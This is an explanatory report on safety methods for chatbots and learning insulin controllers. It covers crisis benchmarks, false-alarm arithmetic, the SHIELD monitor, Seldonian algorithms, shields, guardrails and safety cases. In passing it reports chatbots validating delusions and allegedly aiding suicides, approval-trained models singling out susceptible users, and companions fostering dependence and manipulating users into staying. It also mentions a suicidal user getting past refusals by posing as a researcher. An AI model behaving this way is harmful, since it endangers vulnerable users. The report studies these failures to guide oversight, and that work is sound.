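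Another test, Psychosis-bench, uses 12-turn conversations. A second language model scores how much each reply supports a delusion, whether it helps the user do something harmful, and whether it offers help. The better chatbots support the delusion less from the start and offer help earlier and more consistently.

Unlike a list of isolated questions, these tests give the chatbot a user with particular circumstances. But they include only the vulnerabilities their designers thought of. Morrin and colleagues want to add eating disorders and neurodivergence, along with users who show no vulnerability at first.

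A warm manner can also help most users and harm a few. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, explain that skilled therapists acknowledge a patient's pain but also gently question distorted thoughts. If a patient says that he is a burden to everyone, the therapist may suggest that they look at the evidence together. Chatbots trained on human feedback tend to agree instead. Sympathy may be all that someone needs after a bad day at work, but agreement is dangerous for someone who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him. This is a clinical argument rather than an experiment, but it fits the simulations by Williams and colleagues, in which models trained on approval learnt to single out susceptible users and behaved well with most others.

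### How many users are in crisis

*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so these small percentages come to about 1,050,000 and 490,000 people.

We cannot tell from a weekly rate how many people are ever in crisis. At a weekly rate of 0.15%, the share over a year would still be 0.15% if the same people were in crisis every week, but nearly 8% if they were different people each week. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, which is another reason not to treat vulnerable users as a fixed group.

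These estimates also do not show that ChatGPT caused any of the crises. People already in distress may turn to a chatbot because it is free and available at any hour. To find out whether it helps or harms them, researchers would need to compare them with similar people who do not use one.

Clinicians' reports give more detail about what happens. Morrin and colleagues, several of whom are psychiatrists, write that many clinicians are seeing a minority of users drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Other users sleep badly, cannot stop using the chatbot or withdraw from people, even when none of its replies looks unsafe. Such reports can reveal a new kind of harm but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the similar users who came to no harm.

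Lawsuits and press reports describe some deaths in detail, but their claims about the chatbot's role are often only allegations. In April 2025 a 16-year-old boy in California died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, including more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. The chatbot allegedly gave him instructions and offered to help write a note. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier case in which parents allege that a relationship with an AI companion contributed to their 14-year-old's suicide. People other than the user may also be harmed. In August 2025 a 56-year-old man killed his mother and then himself. Conversations he had posted online appeared to show ChatGPT validating his belief that she had poisoned him.

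Transcripts can show whether a chatbot wrote what a boy's family alleges, but whether it harmed him depends on what he would have done if it had replied differently or if he had never used it.

### Why danger is hard to detect in a conversation

Three thousand messages leave a lot of room for mistakes. Suppose a chatbot responds properly to 99.9% of messages from someone in crisis, and its mistakes are independent of one another. The probability that it responds properly to all 3,000 is

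0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. A test that sampled single replies would make this chatbot look excellent.

Real mistakes probably become more common as a conversation continues. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025 it published a 40-turn test of how its models respond to requests about suicide and self-harm. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable, which suggests that developers can reduce the problem. But Morrin and colleagues say harmful spirals often involve hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks, far more than this test covered, and many newer tests use only five turns.

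Memory can extend the problem from one conversation to the next. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a chatbot with memory can follow a user's progress, but can also strengthen a delusion by repeatedly returning to it.

An insulin controller has a sensor that detects the danger it is meant to prevent. A companion usually has only what its user types, and Morrin and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript. A calm person and a highly agitated one may write almost the same words. The patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, while others whose thoughts sound alarming may be no danger to anyone.

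Users may also have reasons to hide what they feel. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear being taken to hospital against their will. One writer has described how, while suicidal, he got around a chatbot's refusals by claiming to be a student doing research. The best predictors of suicide are earlier attempts and self-harm, and most chatbots have no information about these unless the user mentions them.

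Even with a full history, suicide is hard to predict. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Risk can also rise and fall within a conversation, so an assessment that was correct at the start may be wrong by the end.

### False alarms and misses

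These crises are rare, which causes a further difficulty even for an accurate test. Suppose a classifier processes each user's messages for a week and flags anyone who seems to be planning suicide. Its *sensitivity*, the share of people in danger whom it flags, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of everyone else whom it does not flag, is 99%.

If 0.15% of users are in danger, that is 1,500 in every million. The classifier flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which adds 9,985 false alarms. In total it flags 11,335 people, of whom only about 12% are in danger.

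In general, if *p* is the share of people in danger, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the share of other people whom the test wrongly flags, the share of alarms that are correct is

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is tiny, even a small *f* produces more false alarms than true ones. For at least half the alarms to be correct here, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about 0.14% of the other users.

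The developer could make the classifier more cautious. Suppose it then flagged 99% of people in danger, but also 10% of everyone else. It would miss 15 people per million users instead of 150, but false alarms would rise to 99,850. With 700 million users, the original setting would miss 105,000 people and produce about seven million false alarms every week.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. If the chatbot gently asks how the user is feeling, a false alarm does almost no harm, and the cautious setting is better. If a false alarm leads someone to call the police, it can do serious harm. Saltz and Leibowicz write that emergency intervention can be especially risky for minorities who face more violence from law enforcement. They know of no AI company that refers self-harm cases to the police or connects users directly with a human helper.

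*User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, a small study, gives some idea of what a cautious classifier does in practice. In the study, 8% of participants triggered at least one safety alert. A clinician reviewed each alert promptly, and none met the threshold for a phone call. Some alerts may still have been warranted, since a message can deserve attention without being an emergency. The participants were not acutely ill, so the study doesn't show how many real emergencies the classifier would miss.

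### When a chatbot breaks off

Many chatbots respond to signs of suicidal thinking with a fixed message and a crisis number, and some stop discussing the subject altogether. This prevents the chatbot from giving dangerous advice. It may also leave a person without support just when he has finally told someone how he feels.

Ni and Yang use the term "abrupt refusal secondary harm" for the distress a chatbot can cause by suddenly interrupting a supportive conversation with a safety response. Their example comes from an anonymous social media post about a user who felt that a chatbot had given complete empathy until an automated safety warning interrupted the conversation, which left the user distressed and isolated. One such post is weak evidence, and Ni and Yang present the idea as a hypothesis with no data of their own. They argue by analogy with therapy, where suddenly ending treatment without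 a transition counts as abandonment.

Morrin and colleagues also compare a chatbot ending a conversation to therapy or a crisis call being cut short. Patients whose therapy ends prematurely tend to do worse, and people who call crisis lines often improve during the call, so a lost connection can interrupt their recovery. But patients may also leave therapy because it is going badly, and a chatbot is not a therapist. Morrin and colleagues accept that this evidence does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. They conclude that developers should test how a chatbot ends a conversation instead of assuming that stopping is safe.

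There is little evidence that the usual message referring users to a crisis service works. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that in the only study of uptake, roughly a third of users said they would follow the suggestion, and fewer may actually do so. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a phone number is not a safety plan, which a patient and clinician write together to list warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Clinicians also use "warm handoffs", in which one helper puts the patient directly in touch with the next. Research has found these significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety.

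Ni and Yang propose a gradual alternative, in which the chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis. In a crisis, it would acknowledge the user's feelings, say plainly that a safety rule applies and offer a few safe choices, such as a calming exercise or help with writing a message to a friend. It would then check that the user was comfortable with the plan. This may not be better than a sudden refusal, even if it sounds better. A longer conversation gives the chatbot more chances to say something harmful, and a user who finds it comforting may put off calling anyone.

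Developers have chosen different ways for their systems to respond to users at high risk. In a survey of company policies from February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz found that Google's Gemini was supposed to redirect these users without continuing the conversation. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to respond with empathy while directing them to professional care.

The panel in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* (2026) suggested limiting the length of discussions, resetting a chatbot's memory every day and connecting users with crisis services at any sign of distress. Shorter conversations and daily resets would make it less likely that a user gets steadily worse over a long exchange. But a reset would also erase a user's mention of a suicide attempt the day before, and responding to every sign of distress would produce many false alarms.

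### How well added safeguards work

A separate model can check a companion's replies. Ben-Zion and colleagues built one, called SHIELD, by giving an existing language model detailed instructions. It issues a warning when it detects any of five kinds of behaviour, including encouraging emotional dependence, manipulating users into staying and discouraging them from seeing other people. These behaviours are closer to the lonely man's problem than the explicit talk of suicide that most filters look for.

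To test SHIELD, the researchers used other language models to write 100 prompts, some designed to provoke bad replies. They gave these to five chatbots and obtained 498 usable conversations. One of the researchers, who has experience as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the replies inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of these (a sensitivity of 59%) and missed 26. It also wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate conversations it assessed, about 5%.

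Ben-Zion and colleagues describe this as a reduction in inappropriate content from 12.9% to 5.2%, but the lower figure counts a reply as dealt with once SHIELD has flagged it. Nobody tested whether the warnings changed what users felt or did. Given the sample size, the true sensitivity could be from about 47% to 71%.

About 63% of SHIELD's alarms were correct, but that figure depends on how common inappropriate replies were in this test. If 1% of a companion's replies were inappropriate in ordinary use, and SHIELD's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in ten would be correct. Users who kept seeing unnecessary warnings might learn to ignore them.

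SHIELD caught 59% of the bad replies when its instructions defined each kind of behaviour, but 30% when they gave only the names. Llama Guard 4, a model built for safety checks, caught none when the researchers used it as the supervisor. A developer who replaces the supervising model would therefore need to test the safeguard again.

The most serious limitation is that every conversation was a single prompt and reply. Ben-Zion and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can't capture problems that develop over a long relationship, such as the lonely man losing touch with his friends. They also warn that companies may resist such safeguards because their business often depends on keeping users engaged.

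Some purpose-built chatbots use several layers of protection. The generative version of Woebot, a mental health chatbot, checked users' messages before replying and filtered its own answers before showing them. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* reports that a review of all the generated text found no failures of the safeguards the researchers had defined. Yet Olisaeloka and colleagues note four instances of undesired behaviour in the trial, including a message that endorsed being hungover. Both findings can be true because a filter can work exactly as intended and still allow something its designers didn't think to forbid.

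Simpler designs have failed more visibly. HopeBot, which relied on structured instructions to a general language model, did not recognise simulated suicidal messages and offered generic reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care. Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that the most credible safety records came from combining technical filters with crisis procedures and human oversight. Therabot had the most thorough oversight, but they doubt that people could review every conversation in a widely used product. They suggest that classifiers could select conversations for human review, although this would bring back false alarms and missed cases.

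### Counting harm in people

Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies. None defined what would count as an adverse event (something bad that happens during treatment), and only two reported a formal process for monitoring such events. Researchers who do not look for harm may find none, and readers can easily mistake this for evidence of safety.

The Therabot trial illustrates the confusion this causes. Olisaeloka and colleagues count the inappropriate replies that staff corrected as adverse events. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* says the same trial reported no adverse events. Both accounts may be accurate, because the second may be counting only patients who got worse. In a drug trial, researchers would normally define adverse events before giving anyone the drug.

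At the National Academy of Medicine panel, the psychiatrist John Torous said that researchers have neither a list of the harms AI can cause nor standard ways to measure them. Many researchers focus on suicide, which is the most serious outcome and one of the easiest to count. But suicide is rare, so even a large trial may include no cases, and less serious harms may be much more common.

Morrin and colleagues suggest measuring people as well as text. After a short conversation, researchers could ask how certain the user now feels about a belief, whether he would consider evidence against it and how strongly he wants to continue, and later ask how he slept that night. Over longer periods, clinicians could report suspected cases, and patients who agreed could donate their transcripts and let researchers link them to their health records. This would help show how often a crisis follows heavy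 use and whether particular settings make one more likely. It would still miss people who never see a clinician, and the people most suspicious of others may be the least willing to donate their conversations.

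## Methods that keep a learning system within limits

Nobody can retest an insulin controller after every reading that changes it, and trials leave out many of the people it could hurt. Engineers can still limit which changes a learning system may make, or what it may do once it has changed. Four such methods work reasonably well for insulin, but they all need someone to define harm, which is much harder for a companion chatbot.

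### Seldonian algorithms

In most machine learning, a developer chooses a measure of performance, and an algorithm searches for the settings that score best on the data. The developer can subtract points for harm but rarely knows how many to subtract, and when data are scarce, the best settings may have scored well by chance. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) proposed algorithms that must also stay within a limit set by the user. They called them Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Asimov's *Foundation* stories.

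The user supplies a measure of harm, *g*, for which any value above zero is unacceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure, δ. If *D* is the data and *a*(*D*) is the solution the algorithm returns, the requirement is

Pr(*g*(*a*(*D*)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability refers to the data, which could have turned out differently. If δ is 5%, the chance that the data will lead the algorithm to return an unacceptable solution is at most one in twenty.

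A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper bound on the candidate's *g* that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The split is necessary because a candidate chosen for looking safe on some data will look safe on the same data again, even if that was luck. For *m* independent measurements with average *ḡ* and standard deviation *s*, a common bound is

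*ḡ* + *t* × *s*/√*m*,

where *t* is about 1.7 when δ is 5%. Suppose the measurements show how many minutes of low glucose a candidate adds each day, with an average of −2 and a standard deviation of 10. After 100 days the bound is about −0.3, so the candidate passes. After 50 days with the same average it would be about +0.4, and the candidate would fail, although it looks just as good. This bound treats the average as if it followed a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian".

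UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a page from the same research group, explains that the guarantee is not absolute because an algorithm that had to be certain of never causing harm could never act. The page adds that the algorithm must be able to give up, since a user may ask for something impossible or want very high confidence from very little data. According to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the framework, the user can then keep the existing solution. The paper also points out that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is Seldonian. The guarantee therefore protects people only from bad changes and does not help them if the existing solution is harmful.

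### The diabetes experiment

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on a bolus calculator, which tells people with type 1 diabetes how much insulin to inject before a meal. The patient was a simulated adult in a program that American regulators accept as a substitute for animal trials. The calculator used the formula

dose = (glucose − 108)/*CF* + carbohydrate/*CR*,

where *CF* is how far one unit should lower glucose and *CR* is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit should cover. A lower *CR* means more insulin. If the patient's glucose is on target before a 60-gram meal, a *CR* of 10 gives 6 units and a *CR* of 8.5 gives about 7. Settings near 8.5 often left this patient's glucose too low.

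The researchers imagined a doctor who suggested a *CR* between 8.5 and 11 and a *CF* between 10 and 15. On each simulated day, the calculator used a random pair of values from these ranges. The algorithm then considered 27 candidates, each covering a quarter of the doctor's range. For each candidate, it in effect compared low glucose on the days whose settings fell within that candidate's range with low glucose on all days. Because there were so few candidates, the researchers used all the data for every test instead of splitting it. They made each test stricter, so that every result would be correct with about 95% probability overall. The algorithm chose the candidate with the best predicted glucose control from those that passed. If none passed, it kept the doctor's ranges.

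In 200 trials, the Seldonian algorithm never increased low glucose. An ordinary algorithm with the same 27 options often did when it had little data, even though its performance measure penalised low glucose twice as heavily as high glucose. The extra safety caused little delay, because the Seldonian algorithm began to make changes frequently after about 75 days of data, the point at which the ordinary one had become safe in about 95% of trials.

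The limit applied only to low glucose, and both algorithms increased the time the patient spent with high glucose. In another experiment, the researchers prohibited any such increase, and the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" every time. This was correct, because every candidate either increased high glucose or made overall control worse.

Thomas and colleagues do not propose using this algorithm on patients as it stands. The algorithm can only compare settings that someone has tried, so a real patient would have to spend weeks on varied settings, some of them dangerous, before it had enough data to protect him. The 5% limit also applies to each update separately. If a controller updates itself every month and failures are independent, the chance of at least one harmful change in a year could be as high as 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. To keep that chance below 5% for the whole year, engineers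 could allow only about 0.4% per update, which would require more data each time.

### A Seldonian test for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, adapted the method to chatbots. They took pairs of replies that people had compared separately for helpfulness and harmfulness, and used the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores how helpful a reply is, and a cost model, which scores how harmful it is. They then trained a language model to earn high rewards while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold, and tested it on prompts they had kept back. If the upper bound on its average cost in this test is too high, the method returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the original model.

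In 30 trials with a small model and a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that exceeded the threshold. This barely supports the 10% figure, because the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% for 30 trials without a failure. In another experiment, with one trial at each of five thresholds, the method met all five, while an earlier method without a safety test missed the two strictest.

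The guarantee covers an average, so a model that gives 999 harmless replies and one terrible one can pass. The threshold is also hard to interpret, because comparisons show which of two replies is more harmful but not how harmful either is. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the comparisons equally well but make some passing models fail. The earlier method had extra training terms that helped give zero a meaning by raising the costs of harmful replies and lowering those of harmless ones, but Chittepu and colleagues left them out. Their proof also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts after release as before, which they acknowledge may not hold in practice.

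### Shielding and the Simplex design

Shielding lets the system change in any way but checks each action before it takes effect, whereas a Seldonian test decides whether to accept a change. A shield is a run-time monitor that engineers derive from a model of the environment and an exact safety specification. If an action could break the specification, the shield replaces it with one that cannot. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues, who introduced shields for learning systems in 2018, also described a version that gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from.

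Lui Sha and others developed the Simplex design at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s for systems such as aircraft controls. It pairs a complicated controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers have verified. The complicated controller runs the system as long as the simple one could recover from whatever the complicated one does next. When the system nears a state from which the simple controller could not recover, the design switches control to the simple one.

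Consider one dosing decision. The shield can use the same model as the earlier proof about insulin, which limited a dose to (*r* − 105)/50 units at a sensor reading of *r*. A real shield also has to count the insulin from earlier doses that is still working. If that is *b* units, a new dose of *u* units is safe when

*u* ≤ (*r* − 105)/50 − *b*.

At seven in the evening the sensor reads 190, and 0.6 units are still working.

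1. The controller, which has learnt that one unit usually lowers this user's glucose by 38, proposes 1.5 units.
2. The shield calculates the limit, which is 85/50 − 0.6 = 1.1 units.
3. Because 1.5 is over the limit, the pump delivers 1.1 units.
4. The pump records 1.1 units, not 1.5, as the dose for the controller to learn from.

Engineers could easily overlook the last step. Suppose the new dose of 1.1 units lowers glucose by 44, or 40 per unit. If the controller learnt from the 1.5 units it had proposed, it would calculate a drop of only 29 per unit and propose even larger doses in future.

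As long as the model holds, no dose the shield allows can take glucose below 70 at the end of the four hours, whatever the controller has learnt. But sometimes no dose is safe. If the sensor reads 120 at midnight and 0.5 units are still working, the limit is −0.2 units. Glucose could fall to 60 even if the pump gives nothing more, and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. The shield can only stop the pump and sound the alarm, and the user's safety then depends on waking up and eating something. A better shield would predict further ahead and block doses that might lead to this situation, but it still couldn't rule the situation out, because glucose in this model can drift down without any insulin.

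A Simplex switch has a similar problem. The simple controller might deliver a constant rate of insulin set by a doctor. That works as a fallback if the learning controller malfunctions when glucose is 150, but not when it is 75 and falling. The switch therefore has to act early, but if it acts too early, the user loses most of the benefit of the learning controller. Behdin and colleagues give no rule for when to switch to the fallback policy they recommend.

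### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

The guardrail designed by Bengio and colleagues checks each action against many theories and blocks it if any plausible one predicts too much harm, so engineers don't need to know in advance which theory is right. Their stronger result covers data that are not independent, which is the normal case for an adaptive system because its own actions affect what it observes next.

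The guardrail ranks the theories by their weight, meaning how probable each one is given the data so far. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts is the estimate. For example, an insulin controller might have three theories about how its user will respond to tonight's dose:

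| One unit lowers glucose by | Weight | Probability of dangerously low glucose |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 90% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 9% | 2% |
| 60 | 1% | 50% |

If α is 0.2, the guardrail keeps only the first theory and estimates the risk at 0.1%. If α is 0.05, it keeps the first two and estimates 2%. If α is 0.004, it keeps all three and estimates 50%. With a limit of 1%, the user therefore gets the dose when α is 0.2 but not when it is 0.05 or 0.004. Averaging the theories by weight would give an estimate of about 0.8%.

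According to the theorem, if α is less than δ times the weight the true theory had at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ the estimate will never fall below the true probability of harm. If the third theory is true and began with a weight of 10%, the engineers must set α below 0.005 to be 95% confident that the estimate will never be too low.

The proof relies on a fact about betting. In a fair game, a gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever multiplying his money by twenty, because otherwise he could profit on average by playing until he did. Bengio and colleagues show that 1 divided by the true theory's weight behaves like the gambler's money in a game that is either fair or unfavorable to the gambler. The chance that it ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. If it never does, the true theory always keeps at least a fraction δ of its original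 weight, which is enough for the guardrail to keep considering it.

The researchers tested several guardrails in a simulated game with ten levers. Each lever had ten features that could be on or off, and a hidden list determined which features earned a reward, so there were 1,024 possible theories about what was on the list. A program had up to 25 turns to pull levers and learn from the rewards, but any reward above a certain size caused an explosion and ended the game. The incentive to earn rewards therefore pushed the program towards danger, much as profit might push a company towards danger when it conflicts with safety.

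Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α prevented most explosions by blocking almost every lever, so the program earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. Values in between worked about as well as averaging the theories. With 1,024 equally likely theories and a δ of 5%, the guarantee applies only if α is below about 0.00005. In this game, at least, a guardrail strict enough for the guarantee would probably have been too strict to be useful.

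A limit on each action also allows risk to accumulate. A guardrail that used the true theory but allowed a 10% risk per turn did badly. At that risk every turn, the chance of an explosion within 25 turns would be 93%. When a guardrail rejected all ten levers, the game ended. Rejecting every action would not end the risk to an insulin pump's user, whose glucose keeps changing whether or not the pump acts.

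The method fails if the true theory is not on the list. Suppose the user starts a new medicine, and one unit now lowers his glucose by 80. The data will increasingly favour the theory that the drop is 60, because it is the closest, and the guardrail will approve doses that are too large. A smaller α can't help, because no theory on the list predicts the danger. Behdin and colleagues mention the related problem that learning systems may treat rare disasters as impossible.

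For realistic systems the list would be far too long to check, so a neural network would have to estimate the weights and find the cautious theory. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to correct for the network's mistakes and how to ensure that the system proposing actions has not learnt to exploit them.

### Monitors that raise an alarm

Shields and guardrails can fail unnoticed if the user's body changes in a way the engineers did not foresee. To detect this, a statistical monitor tracks how often harm occurs and raises an alarm if the rate rises. The engineers or the system itself can then restore an earlier version.

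The fact about betting also provides a simple monitor. Suppose a user's doctor accepts dangerously low glucose on 1% of nights and wants to know if the rate rises to 3%. The monitor starts with a score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.03/0.01, or 3, after a bad night and by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, after a good night. It sounds an alarm if the score reaches 20. If the true rate is still 1%, the score stays the same on average, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs.

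This guarantee limits false alarms but not how long the monitor takes to detect a real problem. If the rate is 3% from the first night, the alarm takes around eight months on average. If it is 20%, the alarm takes two or three weeks. In either case the user must first have at least three bad nights, any of which could kill him.

A long good record makes the monitor slower to detect trouble, because the score will have fallen far below 1 before the trouble starts. The usual remedy, introduced by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, is to reset the score whenever it falls below its starting value. The monitor then detects changes sooner, but it will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing is wrong.

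Combining the records of many users also speeds up detection. A thousand users produce almost three years' worth of nightly records in a single night, so a problem that affects them all would show up within days. But if an update raises the rate from 1% to 20% for only one user in a hundred, the combined rate rises to just 1.19%, and the monitor described above would probably never detect the change. The developer would need a separate monitor for each user or vulnerable group, and each monitor would have much less data.

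Behdin and colleagues suggest disturbing a system during development, for example by distorting its readings, to see how well it adapts. Engineers could use the same method to measure how long a monitor takes to respond, by making the simulated user suddenly more sensitive to insulin and counting the bad nights before the alarm sounds.

### Returning to an earlier version

An alarm is useful only if there is something safer to fall back on. Restoring last month's settings works if a recent update caused the harm. But if the user has taken up running, those settings may be even worse, and someone has to find new ones. When no earlier version is suitable, the best option is probably a cautious fixed rate and a call to the doctor.

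To restore an earlier version of a system, the developer must also have kept it. Behdin and colleagues advise developers of constantly learning systems to treat saved copies of a model as "evolving rather than versioned". That may suit the learning process, but a developer without fixed versions could not restore an earlier one in the way OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

### The same methods applied to a companion

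Some of the harm a companion can do is as easy to recognise as a wrong dose. Almost everyone would agree that it should not explain suicide methods or tell a user to stop taking his heart medication. Annotators can label such replies, so a developer could run a Seldonian test on each new version, block bad replies during use and monitor how many get through. The blocking would be less reliable than the insulin shield, since it depends on a fallible classifier instead of a calculation.

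A shield could enforce rules about things a computer can measure exactly. For instance, it could end conversations after an hour or prevent the companion from sending the first message. A developer could prove that such a rule will always be obeyed, however the companion changes, but not that the rule helps, because a lonely man whose conversation ends after an hour might phone a friend or just sit alone.

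Loneliness also takes time to develop. The insulin experiment produced a result every day, and about 75 results were often enough to approve a change. If it takes a year to see whether the man has lost touch with his friends, collecting 75 results from him alone would take 75 years. The developer could combine results from many users, but the guarantee would then apply to the average user, not to him. It would also come too late, since the developer would probably have replaced that version within the year. A monitor would be late too, because users would have had a harmful version for about a year before the first bad results arrived.

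Chittepu and colleagues' test gives quick results because it scores one reply at a time. For the same reason, it would miss harm that builds up over many evenings, since each suggestion to stay in could get a low harm score. The test's assumption about prompts is also doubtful here, because the companion influences what the man writes. If he sees less of his friends, he will have less to say about them and more reason to talk to the companion.

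When people disagree about harm, nobody can supply an agreed *g*. The man might label his evenings with the companion as good, while his sister labels them as harmful. A Seldonian algorithm can accept both definitions as separate limits and approve a change only if it passes both tests. If the two conflict, it will return "No Solution Found", and the man will keep the existing companion, which is what his sister objects to. A developer can avoid this deadlock by using annotators, but then strangers decide what counts as harm.

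The cautious Bayesian guardrail works least well when the harm never appears in the text. Suppose that under one theory the companion gives the man confidence to see his friends, and under another it is replacing them. Both theories predict that he will chat every evening and say that he feels better. If they start with weights of 80% and 20%, they will still have those weights after a year, because nothing he types is evidence for one over the other. The guardrail will include the second theory only if α is 0.2 or less. Whether it lets the companion continue therefore depends on the starting weights and α, which somebody chose before the first conversation.

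Bengio and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with records of harm. One theory may predict when harm occurs and another when harm is recorded, and no data can distinguish them as long as the records are accurate. Once harm goes unrecorded, the theory about the records fits the data better. In the companion's case, a system trained on users' complaints will learn to predict complaints rather than harm. A man who has drifted away from his friends without noticing won't complain about it, so a monitor that counts complaints will miss the harm.

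The developer could look for evidence outside the conversation, for example by asking the man each week how many friends he has seen. The two theories would then make different predictions, and a monitor would have a number to track. His answers would be less reliable than a glucose reading, since he might forget or be embarrassed, and they would become even less reliable if the developer trained the companion to improve them. Behdin and colleagues make a similar point about robot vacuum cleaners, which engineers can measure thoroughly in a factory but which get only occasional feedback in homes.

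Even if a monitor detected harm, it is unclear what the companion should do next. A shield or a Simplex switch needs at least one response known to be safe, such as a simple controller that engineers can verify and that keeps an aircraft flying. A companion's obvious options are to go silent, send a fixed message with a crisis number or end the conversation, but clinicians worry that a sudden break may itself hurt someone in distress.

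Restoring an earlier version is also complicated, because the companion's notes have changed along with the model. If the developer restores only the model, it will still read notes that the harmful version wrote. If the developer also restores the notes from January, the companion may ask the man how his mother is, although she died in March. Neither choice undoes the harm already done to the man, such as the loss of friends who have stopped calling.

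## Safety cases and approved plans for systems that change

Even if the maker of an insulin controller has a proof about its dose limit, a trial in which nobody was seriously hurt and a monitor that raises an alarm, someone still has to explain why these together show that the controller is safe enough to sell. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power do this with a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. A system can meet this standard and still carry some risk of harm.

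A safety case has three kinds of element: claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and people often leave it out because it seems obvious. For example, "nobody in the trial had a seizure, so the controller is safe" lacks an argument that the people in the trial resemble the people who will buy the controller.

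### A safety case for an insulin update

Suppose the current controller revises its estimate of the user's insulin sensitivity once a week, and an update would let it do so every night. The main claim might be that adults who use the pump at home with its approved sensor have less than a 1% chance of a severe low in the first month. A severe low is one in which the user needs somebody else's help. Three smaller claims support the main one.

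| Claim | Evidence | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| The dose limit prevents overdoses | A proof that doses within the limit keep glucose at 70 or above for four hours, and a check that the update leaves the limit's code unchanged | The pump applies the limit to every dose, whatever the controller has learnt |
| Severe lows are rare | A trial in which none of 300 users had a severe low in the first month | By the rule of three, the risk is below 1% with 95% confidence, if future users resemble those in the trial |
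| The maker can correct a problem | Simulations in which the monitor detected a sharp rise in lows within three weeks | The maker has kept the old version and can restore it |

The possibility of an overdose after hard exercise would defeat this case. One unit of insulin can then lower glucose by 60, but the proof assumes that it lowers glucose by 50 at most, so the limit may allow too much insulin. The trial took place in winter, and only 12 of the 300 users did any hard exercise. None of the 12 had a severe low, but that result is consistent with a risk of up to 22%. The monitor does not help either, since it reports lows only after they have happened. The proof and the trial are not independent evidence, because both depend on an assumption about exercise.

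Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. The update may still be safe for runners, but nobody has shown that it is. The maker could lower the dose limit or run another trial with 300 active users. It could also restrict the claim to people who don't exercise hard, but a user who later takes up running may not remember the restriction.

The developer of a companion chatbot could write a similar safety case for a narrow claim, such as that the chatbot almost never explains suicide methods. To argue that the chatbot is acceptably safe for a lonely man, the developer would have to state in the main claim how much loneliness is acceptable and what to compare it with, and there is no agreement on either.

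### The AMLAS method

In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. Define what the component does in the larger system and which safety requirements it must meet.
2. Turn those requirements into ones that testers can measure.
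3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify how the developers trained the model.
5. Verify the model, using data that its developers have not seen.
6. Show that it still meets its requirements once it is part of the larger system.

Each stage has a standard argument, which developers complete with their own evidence. If they find a problem, they may have to return to an earlier stage. In the insulin example, the second stage might turn "avoid severe lows" into a requirement to predict glucose an hour ahead to within 20 mg/dL, including after exercise. Developers would then notice the lack of active users at the third stage, before anyone relied on the trial.

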